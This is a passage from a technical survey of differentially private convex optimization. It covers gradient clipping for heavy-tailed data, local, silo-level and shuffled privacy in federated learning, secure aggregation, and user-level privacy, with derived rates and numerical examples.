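This assumption can fail too. In squared-loss regression, the gradient has a finite k-th moment only if the features have a finite moment of roughly order 2k. Features that follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom have a finite variance but an infinite fourth moment, so even G₂ is infinite.

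### Clipping: bias against noise

A moment bound describes the population, but the privacy guarantee must hold for every possible dataset. The learner therefore has to limit each record's influence, usually by clipping. If a gradient g is longer than a threshold C, clipping shortens it to length C and keeps its direction. C then replaces L as the slope bound, so the noise in the average gradient has a typical length of order

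C√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn) = Cu.

Clipping also introduces a bias, because it systematically shortens the longest gradients. Whenever ‖g‖ > C, we have ‖g‖ ≤ ‖g‖^k/C^(k−1). The average amount that clipping removes is therefore at most

E[‖g‖ · 1{‖g‖ > C}] ≤ G_k^k/C^(k−1).

A higher threshold means more noise and less bias. The two errors are equal when C^k = G_k^k/u, or C = G_k·u^(−1/k), and each is then

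G_k · u^(1−1/k).

Multiplying by D turns this error in the gradient into excess risk, just as for a private mean. With the sampling error, the rate is

G₂D/√n + G_k·D·u^(1−1/k).

The table evaluates this for the running example with G₂ = G_k = 1. The crossover is the number of parameters at which the privacy and sampling terms are equal.

| Moments k | Threshold C | Privacy term | Crossover d |
|---|---|---|---|
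| 2 | 78 | 0.013 | none |
| 4 | 8.8 | 0.0015 | 360 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 0.0005 | 5,000 |
| no limit (L = 1) | 1 | 0.00017 | 36,000 |

When only the first two moments exist, the privacy term exceeds the sampling term for every dimension d if ε ≤ 1. For heavy-tailed data, private training can therefore match the non-private error up to a constant factor only if higher moments exist.

No private algorithm can avoid this trade-off, because it can miss the contribution of a small group of extreme records. If a fraction p of the records have gradients of length p^(−1/k), they contribute 1 to the k-th moment and p · p^(−1/k) = p^(1−1/k) to the mean. As in the lower bound for the central rate, a private algorithm cannot reliably learn the direction of fewer than about √(d ln(1/δ))/ε records, which is a fraction p = u. It therefore misses a contribution of order u^(1−1/k) to the mean. In the running example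 with k = 4, about 166 records with gradients of length 8.8 are enough to cause this error.

Setting the clipping threshold C too low can cause an error that does not shrink as the dataset grows. For example, if 90% of records have the value 0 and the rest have the value 10, the true mean is 1. A learner can estimate it by minimising ½(w − x)². With C = 0.1, the large values contribute only −0.1 · 0.1 = −0.01 to the average clipped gradient. The zeros contribute 0.9w, so the average is zero at w = 0.011, and the excess risk is 0.49 for any number of records. Song and colleagues show that for generalized linear models, clipped gradient descent in effect minimises a different convex loss, which grows only linearly far from its minimum. For other losses, the clipped gradients may not be the gradients of any natural convex loss.

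### Algorithms for heavy-tailed data

The calculation above covers a single gradient, and extending it to training took several years. *Improved Rates for Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Data* (Kamath, Liu and Zhang, 2021) improved on the first bounds. According to Lowy and Razaviyayn, that paper's result for convex losses was of order G_k·D√(d/n) at ε near 1, or 0.032 in the running example, and required smooth losses. Lowy and Razaviyayn dropped the smoothness condition and reached the exponent 1 − 1/k, but only with a bound on the 2k-th moment. With a bound on only the k-th moment, their exponent is 1 − 2/k, which is zero for k = 2.

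Asi, Liu and Tian (2024), in *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, removed the need for additional moments. Earlier proofs had to bound the average of the squared clipping bias over all possible samples, and a few very bad samples can dominate this average. Their algorithm needs the bias to be small only on most samples:

1. Split the records of each phase into several groups.
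2. On each group, run clipped noisy gradient descent with a regulariser that keeps the model close to the previous phase's result.
3. Choose a model that lies close to most of the others, so that a few bad groups do no harm.
4. Repeat with new records and a regulariser 32 times as strong.

The result matches the lower bound up to powers of ln(1/δ) without requiring smoothness, but these powers are large in practice. In (ε, δ) terms, the privacy term contains √(d ln³(1/δ)) instead of √(d ln(1/δ)), which raises it from 0.0015 to 0.018 in the running example with k = 4. Part of the increase comes from requiring the guarantee to hold with probability 1 − δ and not just on average. The algorithm also needs on the order of 10¹³ gradients for a million records.

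A much simpler method works when the learner can compute a bound on each record's slope. For squared-loss regression on a ball of radius R around the origin, the slope is at most (R‖a‖ + |y|)‖a‖. The learner replaces every record whose bound exceeds C with a zero-loss dummy, then runs any standard private algorithm with L = C. Asi and colleagues prove that this attains the optimal rate without the extra logarithmic factors.

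They also give algorithms that need only about n gradients for sufficiently smooth losses. Clipping complicates the privacy proof because an ordinary gradient step would never move two models further apart, but a step that clips only one of their gradients can. The algorithm therefore privately counts how often it clips and stops if the count is too high. Generalized linear models do not need this safeguard, since both gradients are multiples of the same feature vector.

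Some papers bound the moments of individual coordinates instead of those of the whole gradient, which makes their rates look worse. A vector with d coordinates of size 1 has length √d, so both terms of the rate gain a factor of √d. *Differential Private Stochastic Optimization with Heavy-tailed Data* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of this form, √(d/n) + √d(√d/(εn))^(1−1/k). Its simple clipping method attains this rate for ε up to 1/√d, which is only 0.03 in the running example, and a more complex method attains it for ε up to 1.

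### Heavy tails under pure privacy

Until April 2026, nobody had an algorithm that matched the known lower bound for heavy-tailed data under pure privacy. Lowy (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Pure ε-Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Heavy Tails*, found one. Up to logarithmic factors, the optimal rate is

G₂D/√n + G_k·D·(d/(εn))^(1−1/k).

For k = 4 and G₄ = 1, the privacy term is 0.0056 in the running example, compared with 0.0015 for δ = 10⁻¹².

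Clipped gradient descent takes too many steps to reach this rate. Lowy instead adds noise to a finished model, which requires an objective with a bounded slope. The method replaces each record's loss with its Lipschitz extension:

f_C(w, x) = min over v in W of f(v, x) + C‖w − v‖.

This function is convex, never exceeds f, and has a slope of at most C. In one dimension, the extension of ½w² equals ½w² for |w| ≤ C and continues as a straight line of slope C beyond that.

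The extension can move the minimum too far over all of W. This bias is smaller on smaller sets, so Lowy alternates between finding a private approximate minimiser and restricting the search to a ball around it. If the search radius is M times the target radius, one round reduces that ratio to about M^(1/(k+1)). With k = 2 and M = 1,000, the ratio falls to about 10 after one round and about 2 after two, ignoring constants.

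Computing the extension requires solving a separate minimization problem for each record. Lowy combines these into one convex problem with a copy of the parameters for every record, so 10,000 records and 1,000 parameters give about ten million variables. The solver must also certify its accuracy, because pure privacy requires that the sensitivity bound always hold. The running time is polynomial with high probability, and it is always polynomial if L is finite and not too large, or for certain losses such as the absolute value on a ball. Lowy leaves open whether the method can be made practical for training machine learning models.

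### Rates by assumption

The table sets all scale factors (L, D, λ, ‖w*‖ and G_k) to 1 and omits constants and most logarithmic factors. The last column uses n = 1,000,000, d = 1,000, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹² unless it gives other values.

| Assumption | Excess risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss, bounded slope | 1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn) | 0.0012 |
| The same, with growth exponent θ | (1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn))^(θ/(θ−1)) | 0.00012 for θ = 4 |
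| The same, with strong convexity | 1/n + d ln(1/δ)/(ε²n²) | 0.000001 |
| Convex loss, bounded slope, δ = 0 | 1/√n + d/(εn) | 0.0020 |
| Bounded ℓ₁ norm, bounded gradient coordinates | √(ln d/n) + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn) | 0.0028 |
| The same, with a smooth loss and large d | √(ln d/n) + (ln d/(εn))^(2/3) | 0.0043 for d = 10⁶ |
| Unconstrained generalized linear model, bounded slope, features of rank r | 1/√n + min{1/√(εn), √(r ln(1/δ))/(εn)} | 0.0011 for r = 100 |
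| Convex loss, bounded k-th gradient moment | 1/√n + (√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn))^(1−1/k) | 0.0025 for k = 4 |
| The same, with δ = 0 | 1/√n + (d/(εn))^(1−1/k) | 0.0066 for k = 4 |

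## Whom the data are protected from: the public, the server or everyone

Every rate so far assumes that one party sees all the raw records and releases only a private model. Hospitals may not be allowed to hand their records to such a party, and phone users may not want to. Federated learning leaves the data with their holders, who exchange model updates, usually through a server. But gradients can expose the records they were computed from, so the holders also have to make their messages private. The amount of noise this requires depends on who might read the messages.

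### Four trust models

Central privacy, the model used so far, protects people only from the public. Local privacy protects them from everyone, including the server, by having each person randomise their record before sending anything. The randomised message must be differentially private by itself. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when the statistician Warner proposed that survey respondents randomise their answers to sensitive questions.

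Silo-level privacy lies between the two. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Private Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server*, call it inter-silo record-level differential privacy. For example, patients may trust their own hospital but not the server or the other hospitals. For any two versions of an institution's data that differ in one record, everything the institution sends during training must satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality, whatever the other institutions hold and send. The server's broadcasts and the final model are then also private by post-processing.

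The shuffled model adds an intermediary that collects everyone's messages and forwards them to the server in random order. The server sees only the shuffled collection, so the privacy guarantee applies to that collection.

| Model | Who sees a raw record | What must be differentially private |
|---|---|---|
| Local | only the person it describes | each person's messages |
| Silo-level | the person's own institution | each institution's messages |
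| Shuffled | the person's own device or institution | all messages together, after mixing |
| Central | the server | the released model |

Silo-level privacy is the same as local privacy when each institution holds one record, and essentially the same as central privacy when there is only one institution. Any silo-level guarantee also implies a central one with the same privacy budget, because each record affects the data of only one institution. A central guarantee does not imply a silo-level one, because a centrally private algorithm may let institutions send exact gradients and have the server add the noise.

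### Why separate holders need more noise

Suppose N holders have m records each, and the task is again to estimate a mean of vectors of length at most 1. Replacing one record moves its holder's average by at most 2/m. The Gaussian mechanism therefore adds noise with a typical length of order √(d ln(1/δ))/(εm) to that average. When the server averages the N messages, the independent noise vectors partly cancel, and the noise becomes √N times shorter:

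√(d ln(1/δ))/(εm√N).

With a trusted party, the error was √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn). Since n = N·m, this is √N times smaller than the error from averaging noisy messages. Pooling the raw records divides the sensitivity by N, but averaging noisy messages divides the noise by only √N.

The table shows different ways of splitting the million records of the running example. The sampling term is 0.001 in every row, and the crossover is the number of parameters at which the two terms are equal.

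| Holders N | Records each, m | Privacy term, d = 1,000 | Crossover d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.00017 | 36,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.0017 | 360 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.017 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.17 | none |

The crossover is at d = ε²m/ln(1/δ), which does not depend on N. Recruiting more hospitals of the same size lowers both terms by the same factor, so the model becomes more accurate but the ratio of the privacy term to the sampling term does not change. Joining is still worthwhile, because a hospital with 10,000 records that trained alone under the same budget would have a sampling term of 0.01 and a privacy term of 0.017, each ten times the corresponding term for the 100 hospitals together.

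The data holders could try to share the noise. If each of 100 hospitals added one hundredth of the variance that a trusted party would use, the total would be exactly as noisy as in the central model. But if the server can read each hospital's message, only that hospital's share of the noise protects its records. For a single release, the hospital's own guarantee would weaken from ε = 1 to about ε = 11. With a million phones, each phone's guarantee would weaken to about ε = 9,700, which is no protection at all. Sharing the noise is therefore safe only if the server cannot read individual messages.

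### The price of trusting nobody

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2012), in *Privacy Aware Learning*, worked out the cost of local privacy for δ = 0. One of their examples is a medical study whose participants would be embarrassed to reveal their drug use but would benefit from a good model of cancer risk. For ε up to about 1, the optimal excess risk is, up to constants,

LD · √d/(ε√n),

as long as this is below LD. A learner without privacy would have the same error with only ε²n/d records. In the running example, a million locally private records are therefore worth about 1,000 ordinary ones, and the error is 0.032.

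This is well below the 0.17 in the last row of the table, even though δ = 0 is the stricter guarantee. The table's figure is larger because it includes the factor √ln(1/δ), which Gaussian noise requires and a better mechanism avoids. In the central model, by contrast, moving to δ = 0 made the privacy term larger.

The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent with one person per step. The server sends the current model to the next person, who computes the gradient g of their own loss and returns a random vector z that equals g on average. The server then takes a step against z. To choose z when g has length 1, the person can proceed as follows:

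1. Flip a coin that lands heads with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), or 73% for ε = 1.
2. After heads, pick a uniformly random direction from the half of the sphere that faces g. After tails, pick one from the opposite half.
3. Send a vector of fixed length B in that direction.

If g is shorter than 1, the person first rounds it at random to a unit vector along g or against it. No direction is more than e^ε times more likely under one gradient than under another, so the message is ε-private. In many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to g, and its component along g is typically of order 1/√d. The message z therefore needs a length B of order √d/ε to equal g on average. For 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, B is about 86, so every message is 86 times as long as the unit vector it hides. The standard bound for gradient descent with such messages is DB/√n, which gives 0.086, or 0.032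 without the constants.

Duchi and colleagues use a biased coin in the same way for gradients with bounded coordinates, and note that Laplace noise, the usual choice for δ = 0, is substantially worse. *Protection Against Reconstruction and Its Applications in Private Federated Learning* (2018) analyses the same kind of training for losses that curve upward at the minimum. Gradient descent on locally private gradients has the optimal dependence on d and ε for these losses too.

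The lower bound comes from a limit on how much information a private message can carry. Let every coordinate of a record be +1/√d or −1/√d, with one sign more likely than the other by a small margin γ. The population mean then has length γ, and a learner with excess risk well below γD has to discover most of the d more likely signs. A raw record carries information of order γ² about each sign, or dγ² about all of them. An ε-private message carries only roughly ε²γ² about all the signs together, because its distribution can depend only weakly on the record. The n messages together carry roughly nε²γ², and the learner needs order d, so it cannot detect margins below √d/(ε√n). In *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates* (2013), Duchi and colleagues proved general inequalities of this kind and applied them to several other estimation problems.

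#### Does interaction help?

Gradient descent is interactive because each person's message depends on the current model, which depends on earlier messages. For a linear loss, the gradient is the same at every model, so everyone could send their messages at the same time. For arbitrary private messages, the 2012 lower bound covered only schemes without interaction, and Duchi and colleagues left open whether interaction could reduce the error.

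Interaction does not seem to help in the worst case. *Shuffle Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Cheu, Joseph and colleagues, 2021) reports the same optimal rate for sequentially interactive protocols, in which each person answers once but the question may depend on earlier answers, and credits the result to *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation* (2016). Lowy and Razaviyayn extended the lower bound to many algorithms that question people repeatedly. Interaction still helps in practice because it lets gradient descent reach the optimal rate for nonlinear losses.

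### When only the labels are private

In some applications the features are public and only the label is sensitive. A patient's age and district may be known, for instance, while the diagnosis is not. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2026), in *Convex Optimization with Local Label Differential Privacy*, determined the cost of local privacy in this case. With K possible labels, the optimal excess risk is

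LD · √K/(ε√n) for ε ≤ 1.

The error falls to LD · √(K/e^ε)/√n for ε between 1 and ln K. For larger ε, it equals the ordinary sampling error up to a constant factor. The best earlier algorithm for δ = 0 had an error proportional to K instead of √K.

The formula no longer includes the number of parameters. With two labels and ε = 1, it gives about 0.0014 in the running example, compared with 0.032 when the whole record is private. With 1,000 labels, the two values would be equal.

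Each person sends the server a random set of labels, which includes their true label with probability 1/2 and each other label with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), all independently. Because the features are public, the server can compute the gradient that each of the K labels would have produced. It then combines these gradients, with weights that depend on the set, into an unbiased estimate of the true gradient. Only the choice among these K known vectors has to be hidden, so the method doesn't need to add noise in all d dimensions.

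Everyone can send their set at the same time, without waiting for the current model. Chua and colleagues prove that this non-interactive method is optimal even among algorithms that query people any number of times, provided n is at least of order K² for ε near 1. The guarantee is narrower than full local privacy because it only limits what someone can learn about a label beyond what the features already reveal, so it gives no protection when the features determine the label.

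### Hospitals that trust themselves

Patients usually do trust their own hospital, and Lowy and Razaviyayn argue that local privacy is then needlessly strict. Their algorithm for silo-level privacy is a distributed version of noisy gradient descent. In each round:

1. The server sends the current model to all institutions.
2. Each institution draws a random batch of its records, averages their gradients, adds Gaussian noise and sends the result to the server.
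3. The server averages the N messages, takes a step against the average and projects the new model back onto W.

After the last round, the server releases a weighted average of the models. If all records come from the same distribution, the excess risk is, up to logarithmic factors,

LD · (1/√n + √(d ln(1/δ))/(εm√N)).

The proof balances the same three errors as the central analysis of noisy gradient descent. An institution has to hide each record among m others instead of n, which increases the noise variance by a factor of N². Averaging over the institutions reduces it by a factor of N. After T rounds with a well-chosen step size, the bound for smooth losses is

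LD · (1/√T + 4√T · d ln(1/δ)/(ε²m²N) + √T/n).

The last term, which bounds overfitting, is the same as before because replacing a record affects only one institution's batch, and that institution contributes only one N-th of each step. For 100 hospitals with 10,000 records each, the best number of rounds is about 83,000 and the bound is 0.0069, whereas with a trusted server the bound would be 0.0021. That many rounds would be impractical for most hospitals, but later algorithms need far fewer.

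*Private Heterogeneous Federated Learning Without a Trusted Server Revisited* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) achieves the same rate even when the institutions' data follow different distributions.

### Which algorithms the lower bound covers

Lowy and Razaviyayn also prove that, for records from a common distribution, no algorithm in a certain class can have a privacy term below about

LD · √d/(εm√N).

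The theorem requires that every institution take part in every round, that ε be at most √N, and that δ be well below 1/n. The class contains two kinds of algorithm:

- all sequentially interactive algorithms, which may adapt their questions to earlier answers but query each institution only once;
- fully interactive algorithms, which query institutions any number of times, provided that they are "compositional".

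An algorithm is compositional if the privacy guarantee for the whole run is roughly the sum of the guarantees for the individual rounds. A parameter C measures the discrepancy between the two, and the lower bound is weaker by a factor of C². Any algorithm whose privacy proof relies on the standard composition theorems has C = 1. Such algorithms include the noisy gradient descent above and, according to Lowy and Razaviyayn, the vast majority of published private algorithms.

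An algorithm that uses fresh records in every round can fall outside the class, because each round may use the full privacy budget and the sum over rounds is then much larger than the guarantee for the run. One of Lowy and Razaviyayn's own algorithms, for institutions with different data, is of this type. Its C² is about 25 in the hospital example, ignoring logarithmic factors, and the theorem applies to it only if ε is of order 1/m or the number of institutions is bounded. The theorem therefore leaves open whether some algorithm of this type could do better than the rate.

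The proof turns a silo-level algorithm into a central one. Imagine that somebody secretly shuffles the institutions' datasets in every round. An observer would no longer know which message depends on a given record, and Lowy and Razaviyayn show that this improves the central guarantee from ε to about ε/√N. The shuffled algorithm has to obey the central lower bound of √d/(ε′n) with ε′ = ε/√N, and

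√d/((ε/√N) · Nm) = √d/(εm√N).

All the records come from the same distribution, so shuffling them does not change the expected risk, and the same bound applies to the original algorithm. The argument applies only to compositional algorithms because the improvement from shuffling holds for each round separately and has to be added up over the rounds.

The upper and lower bounds differ by logarithmic factors, including √ln(1/δ), which is 5.3 in the example. The central lower bounds show that this factor is necessary with a single institution, but the biased-coin mechanism avoids it when each institution holds one record. The two bounds do not determine whether it is necessary for 100 hospitals.

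### Hiding in a crowd

The same effect can be put to use. If a real shuffler mixes the messages, each institution can work with a budget about √N times larger, and the shuffled messages will still satisfy the original ε. Substituting ε√N for ε in the silo-level privacy term gives

√(d ln(1/δ))/(ε√N · m√N) = √(d ln(1/δ))/(εn),

which is the central one. Lowy and Razaviyayn prove that their algorithm with a shuffler attains the optimal central rate up to logarithmic factors, although the server never sees a raw record.

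Shuffling lets the noise in everyone's reports hide each person's data, so each report needs less noise. Suppose 10,000 people hold one bit each, and each person reports the true bit with probability 0.9 and a fair coin flip otherwise. A single report linked to its sender has an ε of about 2.9. After shuffling, the server can learn only the number of ones, and about 1,000 coin flips add noise with a standard deviation of 16 to this count. One person can change the count by 1, so the shuffled reports satisfy an ε of roughly 0.5 at δ = 10⁻¹². The estimated share of ones is typically off by 0.0024. Without a shuffler, giving every report an ε of 0.5 would raise the error to about 0.02.

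Cheu and colleagues take a different approach, in which the users jointly produce the noise that a trusted party would have added. To contribute a number between 0 and 1 to a sum, a user does the following:

1. Multiply the number by a whole number g and round the result at random to one of the two nearest integers, so that it is correct on average.
2. Add a random integer from a binomial distribution.
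3. Send that many ones, and enough zeros to bring the total to a fixed number of messages.

The server counts all the ones, subtracts the expected noise and divides by g. Each user adds only a little binomial noise, but the shuffler hides which bits came from whom, so the combined noise protects everyone. The standard deviation of this noise in the final sum does not depend on the number of users. With the constants in the proof, it is about 50 for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², compared with 7.6 for the Gaussian mechanism. For a gradient, users repeat the procedure for every coordinate and label each bit with its coordinate.

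How well this works for training depends on how often each user takes part. If everybody contributes to every gradient, Cheu and colleagues obtain a privacy term of √d/(εn), up to logarithmic factors, as in the central model. In practice it is hard to reach the same phone again and again. If each user takes part only once, their best privacy term for general convex losses is

LD · d^(1/3)/(εn)^(2/3),

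which is 0.001 in the running example, compared with 0.00003 for repeated participation when both formulas omit logarithmic factors.

The exponent comes from balancing two errors, one from noise and one from stopping after a limited number of rounds. With T rounds, each gradient is an average over n/T users, so its noise has a length of order √d·T/(εn). Averaged over the run, this noise contributes an error of √T · √d/(εn). Cheu and colleagues smooth the loss and use an accelerated method, which leaves an error of about 1/T after T rounds. The two errors are equal at T = (εn/√d)^(2/3), or 1,000 rounds of 1,000 users in the example. Plain gradient descent has a larger error of d^(1/4)/√(εn), or 0.0056. The one-pass algorithms for the central model do better because they keep their intermediate steps hidden, whereas here the server sees the result of every round.

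The omitted logarithmic factors in Cheu and colleagues' bounds are powers of ln(d/δ), which is about 35 in the example. Including them raises the privacy term to 0.0064 for repeated participation and 0.011 for single participation. Both are below the 0.032 of local privacy but far above 0.00017.

Researchers are still improving the simplest version, in which each person sends one message per shuffle. *Shuffling-Aware Optimization for Private Vector Mean Estimation* (2026) constructs a mechanism for estimating vector means. When ε is small, its error asymptotically matches a lower bound for unbiased one-message protocols. Designing such a mechanism is difficult because the privacy guarantee after shuffling depends on the number of users as well as on how each person's data are randomised.

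### Whom a shuffler asks people to trust

The shuffler must hide from the server who sent each message. Privacy proofs usually assume that it does. *The Privacy Blanket of the Shuffle Model* (2019), for example, treats the shuffler as "a perfectly secure primitive". Lowy and Razaviyayn assume that the server can decrypt the messages and the shuffler cannot, so neither can link a readable message to its sender without the other's help. Cheu and colleagues list several ways to build a shuffler, including secure hardware and onion routing, which passes encrypted messages through a chain of relays.

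If the shuffler and the server collude, people have only the protection that their own messages provide. In Lowy and Razaviyayn's algorithm, this is a silo-level guarantee with a budget of about ε√N, where N is the number of silos. With ε = 1, the budget is about 10 for 100 hospitals, which is weak, and about 1,000 for a million phones.

Users also have to trust one another. *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling* (2023) notes that the shuffle model assumes all parties follow the protocol faithfully and do not collude. If some users add no noise, the others have weaker privacy. *The Limits of Pan Privacy and Shuffle Privacy for Learning and Estimation* (2020) calls this reliance undesirable and uses a more robust definition, under which the guarantee holds whenever at least a fraction γ of the users behave correctly. The privacy of Cheu and colleagues' protocol degrades gradually. If only half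 of the users add noise, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of √2, and ε rises from 1 to about 1.4.

*Private Summation in the Multi-Message Shuffle Model* (2020) points out that anonymity can also fail if users randomise their data in different ways, because the server may be able to tell whose message is whose, and shuffling then adds no protection. It also warns that some interactive versions of the model require significantly more trust, because the shuffler becomes an active go-between for the server and the users. Cheu and colleagues avoid this by having the shuffler do the same simple job in every round.

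### Revealing only the sum

Gradient descent needs only the sum of the gradients. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets a server compute this sum without seeing the individual gradients. In a basic version, every pair of data holders agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its gradient and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose three hospitals hold the numbers 4, 7 and 2 and compute modulo 100. The first and second share the secret 31, the first and third share 58, and the second and third share 90. The first hospital sends 4 + 31 + 58 = 93. The second sends 7 − 31 + 90 = 66. The third sends 2 − 58 − 90, which is 54 modulo 100. Each message looks like a random number between 0 and 99, but the three add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100, the same as 4 + 7 + 2.

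The exact sum is not differentially private, so the hospitals still need to add noise. Because the server sees only the total, they can safely split the noise, with each of the N hospitals adding one N-th of the variance that a trusted party would use. The total then has the same noise as in the central model, and each training step is as accurate as if a trusted party had computed it. The analysis of the 2019 algorithm allows every intermediate model to be public, so the server may see all the noisy sums. If all hospitals contribute their full gradients in every round, training achieves the central rate, apart from rounding errors.

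These secrets hide a message perfectly only if the secret and the message are both whole numbers in a fixed range. Ordinary Gaussian noise takes arbitrary real values, which no computer can send exactly. Holders therefore round their gradients to a grid and add whole-number noise, for example from a binomial or discrete Gaussian distribution. The grid has to be fine enough to keep the rounding error small, and the range wide enough that the sum rarely wraps around. Cheu and colleagues use bits for a similar reason, and they criticise Lowy and Razaviyayn's shuffled algorithm for assuming that users can send vectors of real numbers.

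Secure aggregation removes the need for a shuffler, but the holders still depend on one another. If 99 of 100 hospitals collude with the server, they can subtract their own numbers and noise from the total. Only the last hospital's own share of the noise then protects its records, which for a single sum means an ε of about 11 instead of 1. The guarantee also holds only against a server that cannot break the cryptography, whereas silo-level noise protects even against a server with unlimited computing power. If a hospital drops out halfway, some secrets no longer cancel and the total lacks that hospital's share of the noise.

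## What is protected: one record or everything a person contributed

The guarantees so far hide one record, which is enough when each person appears in the data once. But a phone may hold 100 messages by the same person, and hiding each message separately may not hide what they have in common. User-level privacy protects everything a person contributed. Two datasets are now neighbours if they differ in all of one user's records, and the (ε, δ) inequality stays the same. In this section, N users hold m records each and, until the last part, trust the server with their raw data.

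### One message or the whole phone

Suppose a company trains a keyboard model on 10,000 phones with 100 messages each. With record-level privacy, an observer of the model learns little about whether the data contain a particular message about a medical diagnosis. But if the phone's owner mentions the illness in 60 messages, hiding any one of them still leaves the effect of the other 59 in the model.

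Replacing a user's m records amounts to m successive single replacements, each of which can multiply a probability by e^ε. A record-level (ε, δ) guarantee therefore becomes an (mε, m·e^((m−1)ε)·δ) guarantee for the user. If a user contributed 100 messages and the record-level ε is 1, the user-level ε is 100. The user-level δ is far above 1 even if the record-level δ is 10⁻¹², so the definition no longer guarantees anything.

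The simplest remedy is to run a record-level algorithm with a budget of ε/m and a correspondingly smaller δ. Leaving aside the small change in ln(1/δ), the privacy term becomes

LD · √(d ln(1/δ))/((ε/m)·Nm) = LD · √(d ln(1/δ))/(εN).

This is m times the record-level term, or 0.017 instead of 0.00017 for the 10,000 phones. The new term does not depend on m, so it would be the same if the company collected only one message from each phone, and the other 99 messages reduce only the sampling error.

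### Averaging each user's records first

The simple conversion covers the case where replacing one user reverses all m of that user's gradients. This is very unlikely if all records are independent draws from the same population. Let gᵢ be the average gradient of user i's records at a fixed model w. Its expected squared distance from the population gradient is at most L²/m, so most users' averages lie within about L/√m of each other, which is 0.1 for m = 100 and L = 1.

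Exchanging one typical user for another therefore moves the mean of all N averages by only about 2L/(N√m), instead of the 2L/N that the simple conversion allows for. If noise on this smaller scale were enough, the privacy term would be

LD · √(d ln(1/δ))/(εN√m).

This is √m times the record-level term, or 0.0017 for the 10,000 phones. Each row of the table splits the running example's million records differently. The sampling term is 0.001 in every row, and the last column gives the number of parameters at which the privacy term with averaging equals the sampling term.

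| Users N | Records each, m | Privacy term, simple conversion | Privacy term, averaging | Crossover d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 | 36,000 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.017 | 0.0017 | 360 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.0053 | 36 |

The sampling and privacy terms cross over at d = ε²N/ln(1/δ), which depends on the number of users, N, but not on the number of records per user, m. With silo-level privacy, the crossover depended only on the number of records per institution. Doubling m divides both terms by about 1.4, while doubling N halves the privacy term. In *Learning with User-Level Privacy* (2021), Levy, Sun and colleagues therefore recommended recruiting more users over collecting more records from each.

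No algorithm can improve on this dependence on N, m and d in the worst case. The proof uses the linear loss again, with normally distributed records. The average of a user's m records then contains all the information in those records about the population mean. N users with m records each are therefore equivalent to N users with one record each and a standard deviation √m times smaller. Dividing the record-level lower bound for N records by √m gives the result.

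### When one user is unlike the rest

The privacy guarantee must also hold for atypical users, such as someone who writes all their messages in another language or fills a phone with copies of one unusual message. That user's average gradient can be as far as 2L from everyone else's, and noise scaled to L/√m would not hide that difference.

Levy and colleagues first privately estimate where most of the averages lie. For a single number and a concentration radius τ, their method divides the range into bins of width 2τ and noisily chooses a bin near the median. It then clips every user's average to an interval of length 4τ around that bin, so no user can shift the mean by more than 4τ/N. For vectors, the method first applies a random rotation to spread each deviation evenly over the coordinates, then treats each coordinate separately.

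With d coordinates, each gets only about ε/√d of the privacy budget, so finding the right bin takes about √d/ε users. The constants increase this number further. For 1,000 parameters at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻¹², the bound on the probability of failure when estimating a single mean drops below 1 only at roughly 70,000 users.

### Gradients at a model that has seen the data

There is a second difficulty. The averages lie within about L/√m of the population gradient at any model chosen in advance, but gradient descent evaluates them at models that it has trained on the same messages. Levy and colleagues deal with this by requiring the averages to be close at every model in W at once. This can increase the radius by a factor of √d, which raises the privacy term to

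LD · d√(ln(1/δ))/(εN√m).

For the phones, this error is 0.053, three times that of the simple conversion. The averaging method would do better only if each user had more than d = 1,000 messages.

Bassily and Sun (2023), in *User-level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates*, removed the extra √d by using differential privacy. Because the current model is a private function of the data, it can depend only weakly on any one user's messages. If a user's average is farther than τ from the population gradient with probability γ at a model fixed in advance, the probability at the trained model is at most e^(2ε)γ + δ. For ε = 1, the factor e^(2ε) is about 7.4. Since γ falls very rapidly as τ grows, a slightly larger τ offsets this factor.

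The theorem requires a smooth loss, at least about √d/ε users, and no more than max(√d, ε²N/√d) records per user. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the phones meet these conditions. There are 10,000 users, above the minimum of 32, and each has 100 messages, below the maximum of 316.

However, the bound has a logarithmic factor of order ln N · ln(1/δ), or about 250, instead of √ln(1/δ), which is 5.3. Even ignoring other constants, this gives 0.08 for the phones, so at this scale the proven bound is still weaker than the one from the simple conversion.

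### Removing outliers at every step

Spreading the budget over T steps raises the required number of users again. Each step gets about ε/√T, and locating the cluster of gradients with that budget takes about √T/ε users. Asi and Liu (2023), in *User-level Differentially Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, found a way to check for outliers at every step at a cost that hardly depends on T. They build on FriendlyCore, a framework that Tsfadia and colleagues introduced in 2022 for discarding points with few neighbours. Each step works as follows:

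1. Compute every user's average gradient at the current model.
2. Count how many averages lie within τ of each user's average, and take the mean of these counts. If the mean count, with noise added, is below about 4N/5, stop training.
3. Count again with radius 2τ. Discard users with a count of N/2 or less and keep those with at least 2N/3. Between these limits, keep a user with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1.
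4. Average the remaining gradients, add Gaussian noise proportional to τ/N, and update the model.

Any two remaining users each have more than half of all users as neighbours, so they share at least one neighbour and are at most 4τ apart. In a typical dataset all users remain, and the result is the ordinary mean plus a little noise.

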